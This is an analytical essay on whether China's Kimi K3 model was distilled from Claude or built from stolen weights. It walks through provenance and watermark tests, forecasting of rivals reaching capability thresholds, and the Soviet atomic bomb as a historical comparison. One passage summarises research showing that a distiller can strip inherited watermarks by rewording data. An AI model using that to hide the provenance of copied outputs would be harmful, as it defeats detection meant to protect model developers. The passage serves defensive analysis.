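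Anthropic's Opus 4.8 shows how "weeks" and "months" can both seem right. It came out 49 days before K3, and the two models score almost the same on Epoch's index, at 157.7 and 157.3. But Opus 4.8 was already behind the frontier when Anthropic released it. The frontier had passed its level in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 five weeks before the release.

### The accusation and its dates

On 21 July, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable while evading detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes both statements. In September, the NSA, CISA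 and the FBI repeated the accusation in the advisory that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected.

Several American specialists doubt that distillation alone explains K3. Fedasiuk expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Chan, the Brookings specialist, wrote that K3 proves Chinese capabilities are real and not just the result of distillation. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, said that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. His view deserves some extra weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that distillation is nowhere near the whole explanation.

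Fable 5 was available only briefly before K3 came out, which limits how much it could have contributed. Anthropic released it on 9 June, 37 days before K3. On 12 June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw it over a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards), as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access. If the suspension lasted two weeks, Fable 5 was available for only 23 days before K3's release.

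That is still long enough to collect useful data. A dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 would take roughly 250,000 to 700,000 exchanges, which Alibaba's alleged campaign could have generated in a few hours at its peak. But K3's pretraining data reportedly ends in early 2026, months before Fable 5 existed, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for late fine-tuning or to grade K3's answers, but not for most of the training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer, and the agencies name several that they say it distilled.

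The advisory's list of DeepSeek's teacher models is less plausible. By Epoch's release dates, at least eight of the 12 American models on it, including GPT-5, came out after the original R1 was released on 20 January 2025. Claude 3.7, for example, came out that February, and Grok 4 that July.

Even if the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, the list doesn't fit their own dates. They say DeepSeek collected the data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. The agencies probably merged records from different periods. Their claim about K3 could still be true, and its dates are at least possible, but an analyst should give their lists less weight than those in a typical government advisory.

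### Traces with innocent explanations

Account logs are the most direct evidence that a company collected a model's outputs, but they don't show what the company did with them. Moonshot's engineers might have used Claude to write software or to compare it with their own model, and the advisory describes MiniMax using Claude for internal programming. Resellers also mix traffic from many customers, which makes it easier to attribute requests to the wrong company. Large volumes of repetitive prompts for reasoning or grades are harder to explain innocently.

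K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. One user quoted by Mowshowitz found that it did so about one time in ten. A model can learn to do this from the many Claude conversations on the web, or from public datasets that other people built with Claude. We also can't tell from the name which Claude model the text came from.

Other users noticed that K3's reasoning follows the same pattern as Claude's, for example by ending with decisions about formatting. Training on web text is a weaker explanation for this, because Anthropic normally shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning. One researcher found that when a question involves investing in Anthropic, K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that an AI bubble will burst, which would be a strange trait for Moonshot to have trained in deliberately.

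A watermark could be much stronger evidence, if Bessent meant the term literally. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a weak version of the same preference. If γ is the share of tokens that would be green by chance, and G of n tokens are green, the test statistic is

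z = (G − γn) ÷ √(nγ(1 − γ))

With γ at 50%, 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000 give a z of 4, which would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Such a result would not show whether Moonshot collected the text itself or found it online. Bessent's quoted remark includes no key, test or error rate, and officials sometimes use "watermark" loosely to mean a familiar turn of phrase.

The short interval between Fable 5 and K3 is weak evidence that K3 was distilled from Fable 5. A distiller would release a model soon after getting access to a better teacher, but American companies release strong models so often that almost any Chinese release closely follows one. GPT-5.6 Sol came out seven days before K3, and nobody could have distilled it into a finished model in a week.

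### Strong coding, weaker exploits and mathematics

K3's abilities are very uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it took first place in a ranking of front-end code (the visible part of a website), with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. According to scaling01, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

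UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, found a similar weakness in cyber skills. On ExploitBench, they tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models as 76%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models.

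K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models managed six or seven.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the weakness. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain few good examples. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged API requests to Fable 5 were refused unless the customer chose to send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards off, so they measured skills that a distiller would rarely see.

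Two results fit this explanation poorly. K3 is weak on FrontierMath, even though the problems aren't dangerous and Anthropic has no reason to block them. Mowshowitz also reports that K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of computational biology on which Fable 5 refused most requests. If blocked outputs were the main cause, K3 should have struggled on that test too.

K3's cyber weakness also looks smaller in a fairer comparison with Opus 4.8, its near-equal on Epoch's index. CAISI gave Opus 4.8 a score of 38% in an earlier round of ExploitBench, not far above K3's 32%. The rounds may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, but most of the 44-point gap between K3 and the leading models seems to come from how far ahead those models are.

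As with GLM-5.2, weaker training could produce the same pattern without distillation. Moonshot may have had too few chips for enough reinforcement learning on long tasks, or it may have left attack exercises out of K3's training.

The testers might have missed some of what K3 can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and tools built around American models may work poorly with K3. Refusals weren't an obstacle, because K3 attempted the attacks when asked. Independent testers also disagreed about its cyber skills. One placed K3 near GPT-5.5, and another placed it below Grok 4.5. Uneven abilities are therefore almost useless for telling distillation apart from independent work with fewer chips.

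### How provenance tests work

A provenance test looks for signs that one model was derived from another or trained on its outputs. The most reliable kind compares weights. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they were trained on the same text. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles the original.

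In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Their tests kept working after long fine-tuning. A second version, which compares the models' internal activity, also worked after changes to the architecture or retraining of individual layers from scratch. But these tests need both sets of weights, and they can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs has its own weights.

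Other tests need only a model's answers. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena (2025) compared the next words that models chose for many prompts, using unrelated models as a baseline. Across more than 600 models, the test flagged 80% to 90% of those derived from another model, and 90% to 95% of the flags were correct. K3 is 700 times as big as the largest model tested, which had four billion parameters. The test looked for fine-tuned copies, which resemble the original more closely than a distilled student does.

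The share of a test's positive results that are correct depends on how common copies are among the models tested. Suppose half the models in a trial are copies, the test finds 85% of them, and 92.5% of its positive results are correct. The test then wrongly flags about 7% of the models that aren't copies. If only 50 of 1,000 models are copies, the same test flags 42 or 43 of them, along with about 66 models that aren't copies, so only 39% of its positive results are correct.

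Identifying a teacher model from its student's text is harder still. In 2025, Somin Wadhwa and colleagues found that shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but that patterns of grammar carried over from teacher to student. Their method picks the most likely teacher from a list of candidates, so it can mislead if the real teacher isn't on the list. This is a serious problem when Chinese developers also learn from one another's models, because a model that learned from Claude's student may resemble Claude too.

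Further training weakens most of these signals. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, and a small amount of fine-tuning can teach it to give the right name. Watermarks can survive ordinary training. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta could detect one with high confidence in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. But Leyi Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a distiller can remove an inherited watermark by rewording the data or by correcting the student's word choices. The second method preserved what the student had learned. Finding no signal is therefore only weak evidence against distillation if the developer expected the test.

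### What theft would have looked like

The tests suit different kinds of copying, because theft and distillation leave different traces.

| Evidence | Stolen weights | Distillation | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | match the original, even after fine-tuning | unrelated to the teacher's | unrelated to the leader's |
| Architecture | the original's, unless the thief rebuilds the model | the developer's own | the developer's own |
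| Style and self-description | the original's until retraining | partly the teacher's | mostly its own, with traces of text found online |
| Skills the leader blocks | present once the thief removes the safeguards | often weaker | depend on the developer's training |
| Timing | possible before the leader's release | after the teacher becomes available | no necessary link |
| Leader's records | an intrusion or a very large transfer | many repetitive requests | ordinary use or none |

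K3 doesn't look like a stolen model. According to SemiAnalysis, 69 of the 93 layers in its published design use Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's own method for handling long texts. A thief would have to change a copied model drastically to fit that design. Anthropic can also privately compare K3's public weights with its own, and a match would have let it make a much more serious accusation than distillation.

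K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 cyber tasks. If it were a copy of a leading American model with a 49% chance of success on each task, and the tasks were independent, the probability of failing all of them would be about one in a trillion. That figure is far too extreme because all 41 tasks involve the same browser software, and one badly configured tool could have spoiled every attempt. The result is still further strong evidence against a simple copy.

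A thief could also keep the stolen model hidden and use it to train a separately built model, which would not show up in the weight tests. But the thief could switch off the stolen model's safeguards, so the new model should have learned cyber skills and hard mathematics from complete solutions. K3 is weak in both, which is evidence against it having been trained this way, unless Moonshot deliberately held those skills back from the public version. None of this shows whether another Chinese organisation has stolen weights and kept them secret.

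### Weighing the evidence together

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = starting odds × P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)

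Take the claim that Moonshot deliberately trained K3 on a large set of Claude's outputs, and start from even odds. All the numbers here are illustrative. If the claim is true, suppose there is a 60% chance that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. If it is false, K3 could still have learned the habit from Claude text that other people posted online. Suppose there is a 20% chance that K3's data contained enough such text, which would again make the habit 60% likely, and that the chance is otherwise only 5%. The probability of the habit without deliberate distillation is then

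0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.16 = 3.75, which raises the probability of deliberate distillation from 50% to 79%.

Now add K3's Claude-like reasoning and give it the same probabilities. An analyst who multiplies 3.75 by 3.75 gets a ratio of 14 and a probability of 93%. This is wrong, because text found online could have produced both traits at once. The probability of seeing both without deliberate distillation is

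0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.074

If the claim is true, the probability of seeing both traits is 0.6², or 0.36. The correct ratio is therefore 0.36 ÷ 0.074 = 4.9, which gives the claim an 83% probability of being true. The second trait adds four percentage points, not 14.

More traits of this kind add little evidence. A third raises the correct ratio to only 5.0, while multiplying the ratios as if the traits were independent gives 53 and a probability of 98%. With these inputs the ratio can't rise above five, however many Claude-like habits users find, because there is a one-in-five chance that stray text explains them all.

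Evidence from a different source, such as account logs, can raise the estimate above that limit because stray text on the web doesn't affect it. Suppose the probability that Anthropic would report suspicious Moonshot accounts is 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, since ordinary use or mistaken attribution could also lead to a report. The report then has a likelihood ratio of four, which raises the odds from 4.9 to 19.6, or a probability of 95%.

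In their official statements, Kratsios, Bessent and the three agencies may all have relied largely on Anthropic's logs. If so, the statements repeat one piece of evidence, and multiplying by four for each would badly overstate the case. They would add more if the government had its own source, such as intercepted messages from inside Moonshot. An analyst should therefore find out where each accuser got the information before treating their statements as separate evidence.

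A 95% probability that Moonshot distilled Claude also doesn't measure how much K3 gained from it. The AI researcher Gavin Leech, quoted by Mowshowitz, guessed that 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distilling Claude, mostly from using it as a judge, and that 25% came from tuning for the benchmarks. The 25% figure may be too high, since K3 came second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, which Moonshot couldn't have trained on directly.

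K3 scored 6.3 points higher than K2.6 on Epoch's index. If Leech's 15% applies to that gain, distillation added about one point, or less than a month of frontier progress. If distillation instead explained all of the three or four points by which K3 beat Moonshot's trend, it added about three months of progress. That estimate is probably too high, because K3's size must also have contributed, as would the restricted Nvidia chips that Kratsios says Moonshot was able to use.

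## Combining own progress, distillation and theft in one estimate

Outsiders often can't tell whether a rival already has the leader's weights, is distilling the leader's public models or is working mostly alone. These situations put the rival at different distances from a threshold, so an analyst should treat them as separate branches, each with its own timing and probability.

### The procedure

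1. Name the threshold, the frontier and the quantity. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the public frontier on Epoch's general index. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British assessment that put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The quantity matters too. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates a rival's lag from its catch-up time, which is how long it would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's main example the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12. If the leader has already crossed the threshold, the most useful quantity is the time from now until the rival crosses it.

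2. Make the own-effort projection, and decide whose it is. In Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025, DeepSeek rose from 139.3 points that January to 144.6 in December, or about six points a year, while the frontier was gaining 14. Extending DeepSeek's line has the company falling further behind every year. The best Chinese model has kept a fairly steady lag because different companies have taken turns in front. For a question about the Chinese state, the country's best model is the better guide.

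3. Adjust for distillation once. The measured trend already includes past copying, so the full effect of distillation belongs only on top of a projection without copying. That effect is hard to pin down. Gan attributes about 80% of a follower's progress to what it learns from the leader, which is broader than distillation, but infers this from an assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. With a lag of four months the share is 94%, and with eight it is 58%. CNAS adds that today's effect may not last, since using a teacher to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens probably helps a student differently from grading problems that take ten million.

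4. Add theft as a separate branch. It needs the probability that the rival has the weights, the age of the stolen version and the thief's speed afterwards.

5. Weight the branches so that they add up to 100%. A rival can steal and distil at the same time, so each combination belongs in the branch for whichever route gets the rival over the threshold first.

6. Report the whole distribution, including the chance that the rival crosses by several fixed dates.

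### An example with three branches

Suppose the leader has just crossed a threshold with a model that it will release in a month. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Branch | Probability | Time until the rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent stolen weights | 15% | about 1 month |
| Distillation | 35% | 4 to 5 months |
| Mostly own work | 50% | 7 to 10 months |

In the theft branch, the rival has a version 18 days old, which leaves it 0.6 months of the leader's progress short of the threshold. The rival moves at 0.6 of the leader's speed, so it needs 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 month to close that gap. In the distillation branch, the rival waits a month for the release, then spends three to four months collecting data, training and testing. In the own-work branch, seven months is the average public gap, and the longer times account for there being less copying than in the past.

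An analyst can justify giving 15% to the theft of weights this recent only if they believe that the new model sharply raised the risk, or that the thief has lasting access to the leader's network. The earlier estimate for a hidden theft after a year without disclosures was also 15%, given a 20% annual risk and a 30% chance of disclosure, but it covers a theft at any point in the year. Spread evenly, it leaves little more than 1% for the latest month.

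Using the midpoint of each range,

mean = 0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 6.0 months

With these inputs, the probability that the rival crosses the threshold between five and seven months from now is zero, because no branch covers that period. The median is no better as a summary, because any figure in that range splits the distribution in half. A reader who hears "about six months" will probably assume that six is a likely value, with some error on either side, and will miss the 15% chance that the rival is a month away.

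A better report gives the branch table and adds that the rival has a 15% chance of crossing within three months, 50% within six and 83% within nine, assuming each branch's probability is spread evenly over its range. It also includes what evidence would change the branch probabilities. If a crossing would be visible and none has been seen after three months, the theft branch is ruled out, leaving 41% for distillation and 59% for the rival's own work. If the rival could hide a crossing, three months without seeing one changes the probabilities much less.

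The estimate gives no chance of a crossing between five and seven months partly because its ranges are narrow. Measurement errors are large enough to justify wider ranges, such as two to seven months for distillation and four to 13 for the rival's own work. With these, the mean is still 6.0 months, but the chance of a crossing between five and seven months rises to 25%. That leaves a 75% chance that the crossing falls more than a month from the mean.

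The mean time to crossing also has no finite value if the rival might never cross. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most advanced models. If there is a 10% chance that the rival isn't pursuing the threshold and never reaches it, the chance of a crossing within six months is still easy to state, and falls from 50% to 45%.

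### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. When the theft probability changes, the other two branches share the remaining probability in their original proportions.

| Change | Mean | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 15% | 50% | 83% |
| Theft probability of 5% | 6.6 months | 5% | 44% | 81% |
| Theft probability of 30% | 5.1 months | 30% | 59% | 86% |
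| Stolen version 3 months old | 6.6 months | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Rival a fifth slower, from lack of chips | 7.4 months | 15% | 50% | 53% |
| Leader holds the model for 4 months before release | 7.0 months | 15% | 15% | 83% |

Computing power has the largest effect on the mean because it affects every branch, especially the long one. Over the next three months, however, it barely matters, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the theft inputs. At six months, the release date matters most, since a distiller can't start until it can query the model. An analyst should therefore choose the time horizon before deciding which input to research further.

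If the stolen version is three months old, the thief needs 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 months to bring it up to the threshold. This adds only 0.6 months to the mean, but it reduces the chance of a crossing within three months to zero.

The ranking also depends on how much each input is changed. New chip controls could plausibly slow the rival by a fifth. Experts could reasonably put the probability of theft anywhere from 5% to 30%, and some would go higher. If the analyst knows the rival's chips fairly well but knows almost nothing about its espionage, theft deserves more weight in the sensitivity analysis than its effect on the mean suggests.

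### How the leader's progress changes the rival's distance

Before the leader crosses a threshold, theft can't take a rival directly past it, because the leader doesn't yet have a model that has crossed it. Suppose the leader will cross in four months. A rival that steals a two-month-old version of the leader's model today and then progresses at 0.6 times the leader's speed crosses in (4 + 2) ÷ 0.6 = 10 months. A rival that steals nothing and stays seven months behind crosses in 11 months. But a rival that waits, steals the new model on the day the leader crosses and gets it running in a month crosses in five months.

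Once the leader has crossed the threshold, the rival may be able to reach it by stealing the leader's weights, even if nothing about the rival has changed. The rival's distance then depends on the leader's security as well as on the rival's own chips and staff. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on a series of role-playing games in which the theft of research secrets in the final turn could change the race immediately. Games reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, so this is weak evidence about real races, but it is consistent with the reasoning above.

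The rival's distance also depends on what the leader does next. Gan's equation for a follower is

rival's speed = own research + δ × gap

where δ is the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by learning from the leader. Measure speed so that the leader's is 1. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time then imply that the rival's own research runs at about 0.2 and that δ is about 0.13. Gan doesn't model theft, but the same equation can describe a thief that starts one month behind.

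| After the leader crosses | Rival 6 months behind crosses in | Thief 1 month behind crosses in |
|---|---|---|
| Leader continues at the same speed | 6 months | 2.3 months |
| Leader halts | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| Rival can learn nothing more from the leader | 30 months | 5 months |

A halt doubles the ordinary rival's wait because the rival has less left to copy as it catches up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise argues that if regulation slowed American companies, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and steal. The 30 months is an extreme case, since no leader can completely stop a rival from learning.

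Treating the two countries' dates as independent can produce absurd forecasts. Suppose the leader is equally likely to cross the threshold in six months or 18, and the rival always follows seven months later, in 13 or 25. An analyst who draws the two dates separately will pair the leader's 18 months with the rival's 13 a quarter of the time. The analyst will then conclude that the rival has a 25% chance of crossing first, when it has no chance. The average gap is seven months under both methods, so checking the average won't reveal the mistake.

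The evidence for strong dependence is mixed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve most in the skills where they lag, but it did not find that a stronger rival frontier predicts a stronger new model. The estimated effect was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. The analysis also removes progress common to all developers in each quarter, which would include much of any general dependence on the leader. The result is a reason to doubt Gan's 80%, but it doesn't justify treating the dates as independent.

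### The same estimate from other capitals

A trailing state knows whether it has stolen the leader's weights, but not how close the leader is to the threshold. Suppose the best public model is three months of progress short of it. If the leader holds models for one month before release, it will cross in two months. If it holds them for four, it crossed a month ago. When both cases are equally likely, the mean crossing date is half a month from now, which again is true in neither case.

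*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, suggests that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. Stolen weights would also let the trailing state learn how capable the leader's internal model was on the day of the theft. The trailing state may then know both the leader's position and that the weights were stolen, while the leader knows only its own position.

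Theft matters much less when the leader steals from the trailing state, because a weaker model's weights add little to the leader's general capability, though it could still learn useful methods from them. The trailing state's estimate of the leader therefore needs branches for how long the leader hides its models and how much AI speeds up its research, but should give little or no weight to theft.

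A third state has to estimate how close both countries are to the threshold and how much access it has to their models. It may also be competing with them. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Japanese as well as Chinese models had closed in on the frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected.

Suppose, in the three-branch example, that the rival publishes its weights a month after crossing the threshold by distillation or its own work, but keeps a stolen model secret. A third state with enough chips could then run a model past the threshold in five to six months in the distillation branch and eight to 11 months in the own-work branch. In the theft branch, where the rival is closest to the threshold, the third state might get nothing from it for a long time.

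A stolen copy also gives the third state's hackers a second target, though it may not be an easy one. Dean expects China to reach the highest level of weight security a few months before the United States, because China centralises its AI work earlier and fears American sabotage.

### Two meanings of "unknowable"

Officials may call a rival's position unknowable for two reasons. The first is that they lack evidence about something that has already happened. The rival either has the weights today or it doesn't, and somebody in its government knows. A well-placed source could move the 15% estimate close to zero or 100%. Such a source could also narrow the estimates of how many chips the rival has and how much distilled data it used.

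The other reason is that the theft hasn't happened yet. Even a perfect source inside the rival's government could at most report preparations, such as a recruited insider, and the outcome would still depend on the leader's defences and on luck. An analyst can therefore give only a hazard rate for the theft.

The three-branch example includes only past theft, so it understates the total risk. Suppose a rival without the weights has a hazard rate of 0.3 per year for stealing the new model, and needs a month to get it running. To cross within three months, it must steal the model in the next two. The chance of that is

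1 − e^(−0.3 × 2 ÷ 12) = 4.9%

This applies to the 85% of cases in which the rival doesn't already have the weights, so the rival's chance of crossing the threshold within three months rises from 15% to 19%. By the same method, the chance within six months rises from 50% to 56%.

If a perfect source proved that no theft had happened, the chance of a crossing within three months would fall from 19% to 5%. Further intelligence about the past could not reduce that 5%, but better security that halved the hazard rate would bring it down to about 2.5%. The hazard rate may also change during the forecast, because AI may alter how much expertise a thief needs, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes.

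### Whether a shortage of chips makes theft unimportant

A common objection is that stolen weights are of little use without the chips to exploit them. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, though it acknowledges that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in quality. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the claim in *AI 2027* that China stays three to six months behind through 2028 despite stealing both weights and methods. Its main reason is chips. In its model, making the research workforce 1,000 times larger and every member as good as the best human researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers must wait for experiments.

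This is a good argument that a thief will struggle to keep up after the theft, but a weaker one that theft won't take the thief over the threshold, because even a slow thief may arrive much sooner than it would have without the weights. In the example, the rival that works mostly alone needs 8.5 months on average. A thief with an 18-day-old version would need longer than that only if its speed fell below 7% of the leader's (0.6 ÷ 8.5). With a three-month-old version, its speed would only have to fall below 35%. The objection is therefore stronger when the stolen version is older.

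How much a shortage of chips matters also depends on what the threshold requires. It hardly matters if a few copies of the model are enough, but it can matter a great deal if the threshold is a research operation as large as the leader's. In *AI 2027*, the leader uses 31% of its computing power for its AI researchers and their experiments. A thief would need at least 31% of the leader's total to match both, even if it used none for training or customers.

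Some possible thieves fall below that line and others above it, according to AI Futures Project's figures. It estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. DeepSeek would then have 10% to 20% of OpenAI's total, too little to match the leader's research operation. But in the scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's total into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The Chinese project would then have half to two-thirds of the leader's computing power, well above 31%.

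The objection is therefore much stronger for one Chinese company than for a state that pools its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A country can be short of chips overall and still have enough for one priority project.

If the objection holds in a particular case, the analyst should move the 15% into the own-work branch. The mean then rises from 6.0 to 7.1 months, and the chance of a crossing within three months falls to zero, not counting any future theft by someone better equipped.

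### Common errors

Most mistakes in these estimates leave a visible sign.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Leaving the frontier unstated | Analysts with the same evidence differ by about as long as the leader holds its models |
| Adding distillation to a trend that already includes it | The method, applied to last year's data, predicts higher scores than the rival achieved |
| Using a yearly theft risk for a recent theft | The theft branch has the same weight whether the stolen version is a month old or a year old |
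| Treating the leader's and rival's dates as independent | The rival often crosses first, though no branch explains how |
| Reporting only the mean | The headline figure falls where the distribution has little or no probability |
| Confusing a lag with a waiting time | The forecast stays the same when the leader plans to halt |
| Assuming the rival shares the leader's goals | Every branch ends with the rival crossing |
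| Leaving out future theft | Proof that no theft has happened reduces the theft risk to zero |

Repeated misses in the same direction are another warning, and the agencies' surprise at Chinese and Japanese progress may be an example. A single miss proves little, because an event with a 15% probability should happen about one time in seven. An analyst who has kept the branch weights and the probabilities by date can check many old forecasts together. If the analyst put the chance of a rival crossing the threshold within six months at 50% in ten cases, and the rival crossed in eight of them, the analyst probably underestimated the rivals' own progress or gave too little weight to distillation and theft.

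## The Soviet atomic bomb as a test of the method

In July 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was most likely about four years away. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. Soviet spies had copied American bomb secrets during and after the war, and this is the best-documented case of espionage helping to make a technical forecast wrong. Espionage explains only part of the error, and the records are good enough to estimate how much.

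### The estimate and the test

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium. A country can separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, or turn ordinary uranium into plutonium in a reactor. The reactors of the 1940s needed either graphite or heavy water to keep the reaction going.

On 1 July 1949, a joint committee of the CIA, the armed forces, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission issued its half-yearly estimate of the Soviet project. The committee gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable, according to declassified records that Burr (2009) collected for the National Security Archive. The State Department's covering note added that a project using only heavy-water reactors couldn't produce enough plutonium before mid-1951.

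CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had given President Truman the same two dates a year earlier. In 1946 the agency had given only a range, between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the agency's later estimates became more precise but less accurate.

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest estimated date and 46 months before the most probable one. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The detection network had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. This time, more flights, rainwater samples and laboratory tests confirmed an atomic explosion. The CIA's director told Truman on 9 September that a test was the leading explanation, according to History News Network's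 *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Burr found that CIA analysts were still circulating a paper on 20 September that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

The director then told a congressional committee that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". This was true of the earliest date, but the chairman responded by reading out the most probable date. A week later, CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) again compared the test only with the earliest date, mid-1950. Neither date had come with a probability, so officials could choose after the test which one to defend.

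### What the spies supplied

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235, and then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He gave the Soviet Union detailed written data on the work at both places. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, added sketches of moulds for the explosive charges that compress the plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb by October 1945.

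The first Soviet bomb followed that design. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the project, says Fuchs also revealed the problem of spontaneous fission in plutonium, in which atoms split on their own and can set off a bomb too early. Soviet physicists didn't know about this because they had no plutonium to test.

Stolen documents could not supply the plutonium. Holloway says Soviet leaders didn't know in August 1945 where they would get enough uranium, and found large deposits in East Germany only in 1946. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them in uranium mining and prospecting. Technical problems shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. The project produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had described the American separation process during the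 war.

The spies stayed hidden long enough to keep most of this out of the 1949 estimate. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given Soviet officers uranium samples and a report on the atomic project, was exposed first, and his arrest made news in early 1946. According to AFSA (1950), a memorandum from the American military's codebreaking agency, codebreakers' work on wartime Soviet messages led investigators to Fuchs in August 1949, the month of the test. Fuchs was arrested early in 1950 and Greenglass that June. The memorandum also names Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, but according to it the FBI had no usable evidence against him outside the messages. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that another spy, Oscar Seborer, remained unknown for 70 years.

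### How much time espionage saved

Most published estimates of the time the Soviets gained from spying fall between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone in an interview reported in Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated a gain of 18 months or more from four people combined, including Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled east in 1950. The committee couldn't show that Pontecorvo had spied before then. Burr also writes of "a year or two", citing Holloway's book. Carnegie Corporation (1995) summarises Holloway's view more loosely, as months or even years.

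This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Burr relies on Holloway and the two official estimates come from the same government within months of each other. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time spying saved. Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen data and repeated the work themselves, and they had to solve most of the problems of producing fissile material on their own.

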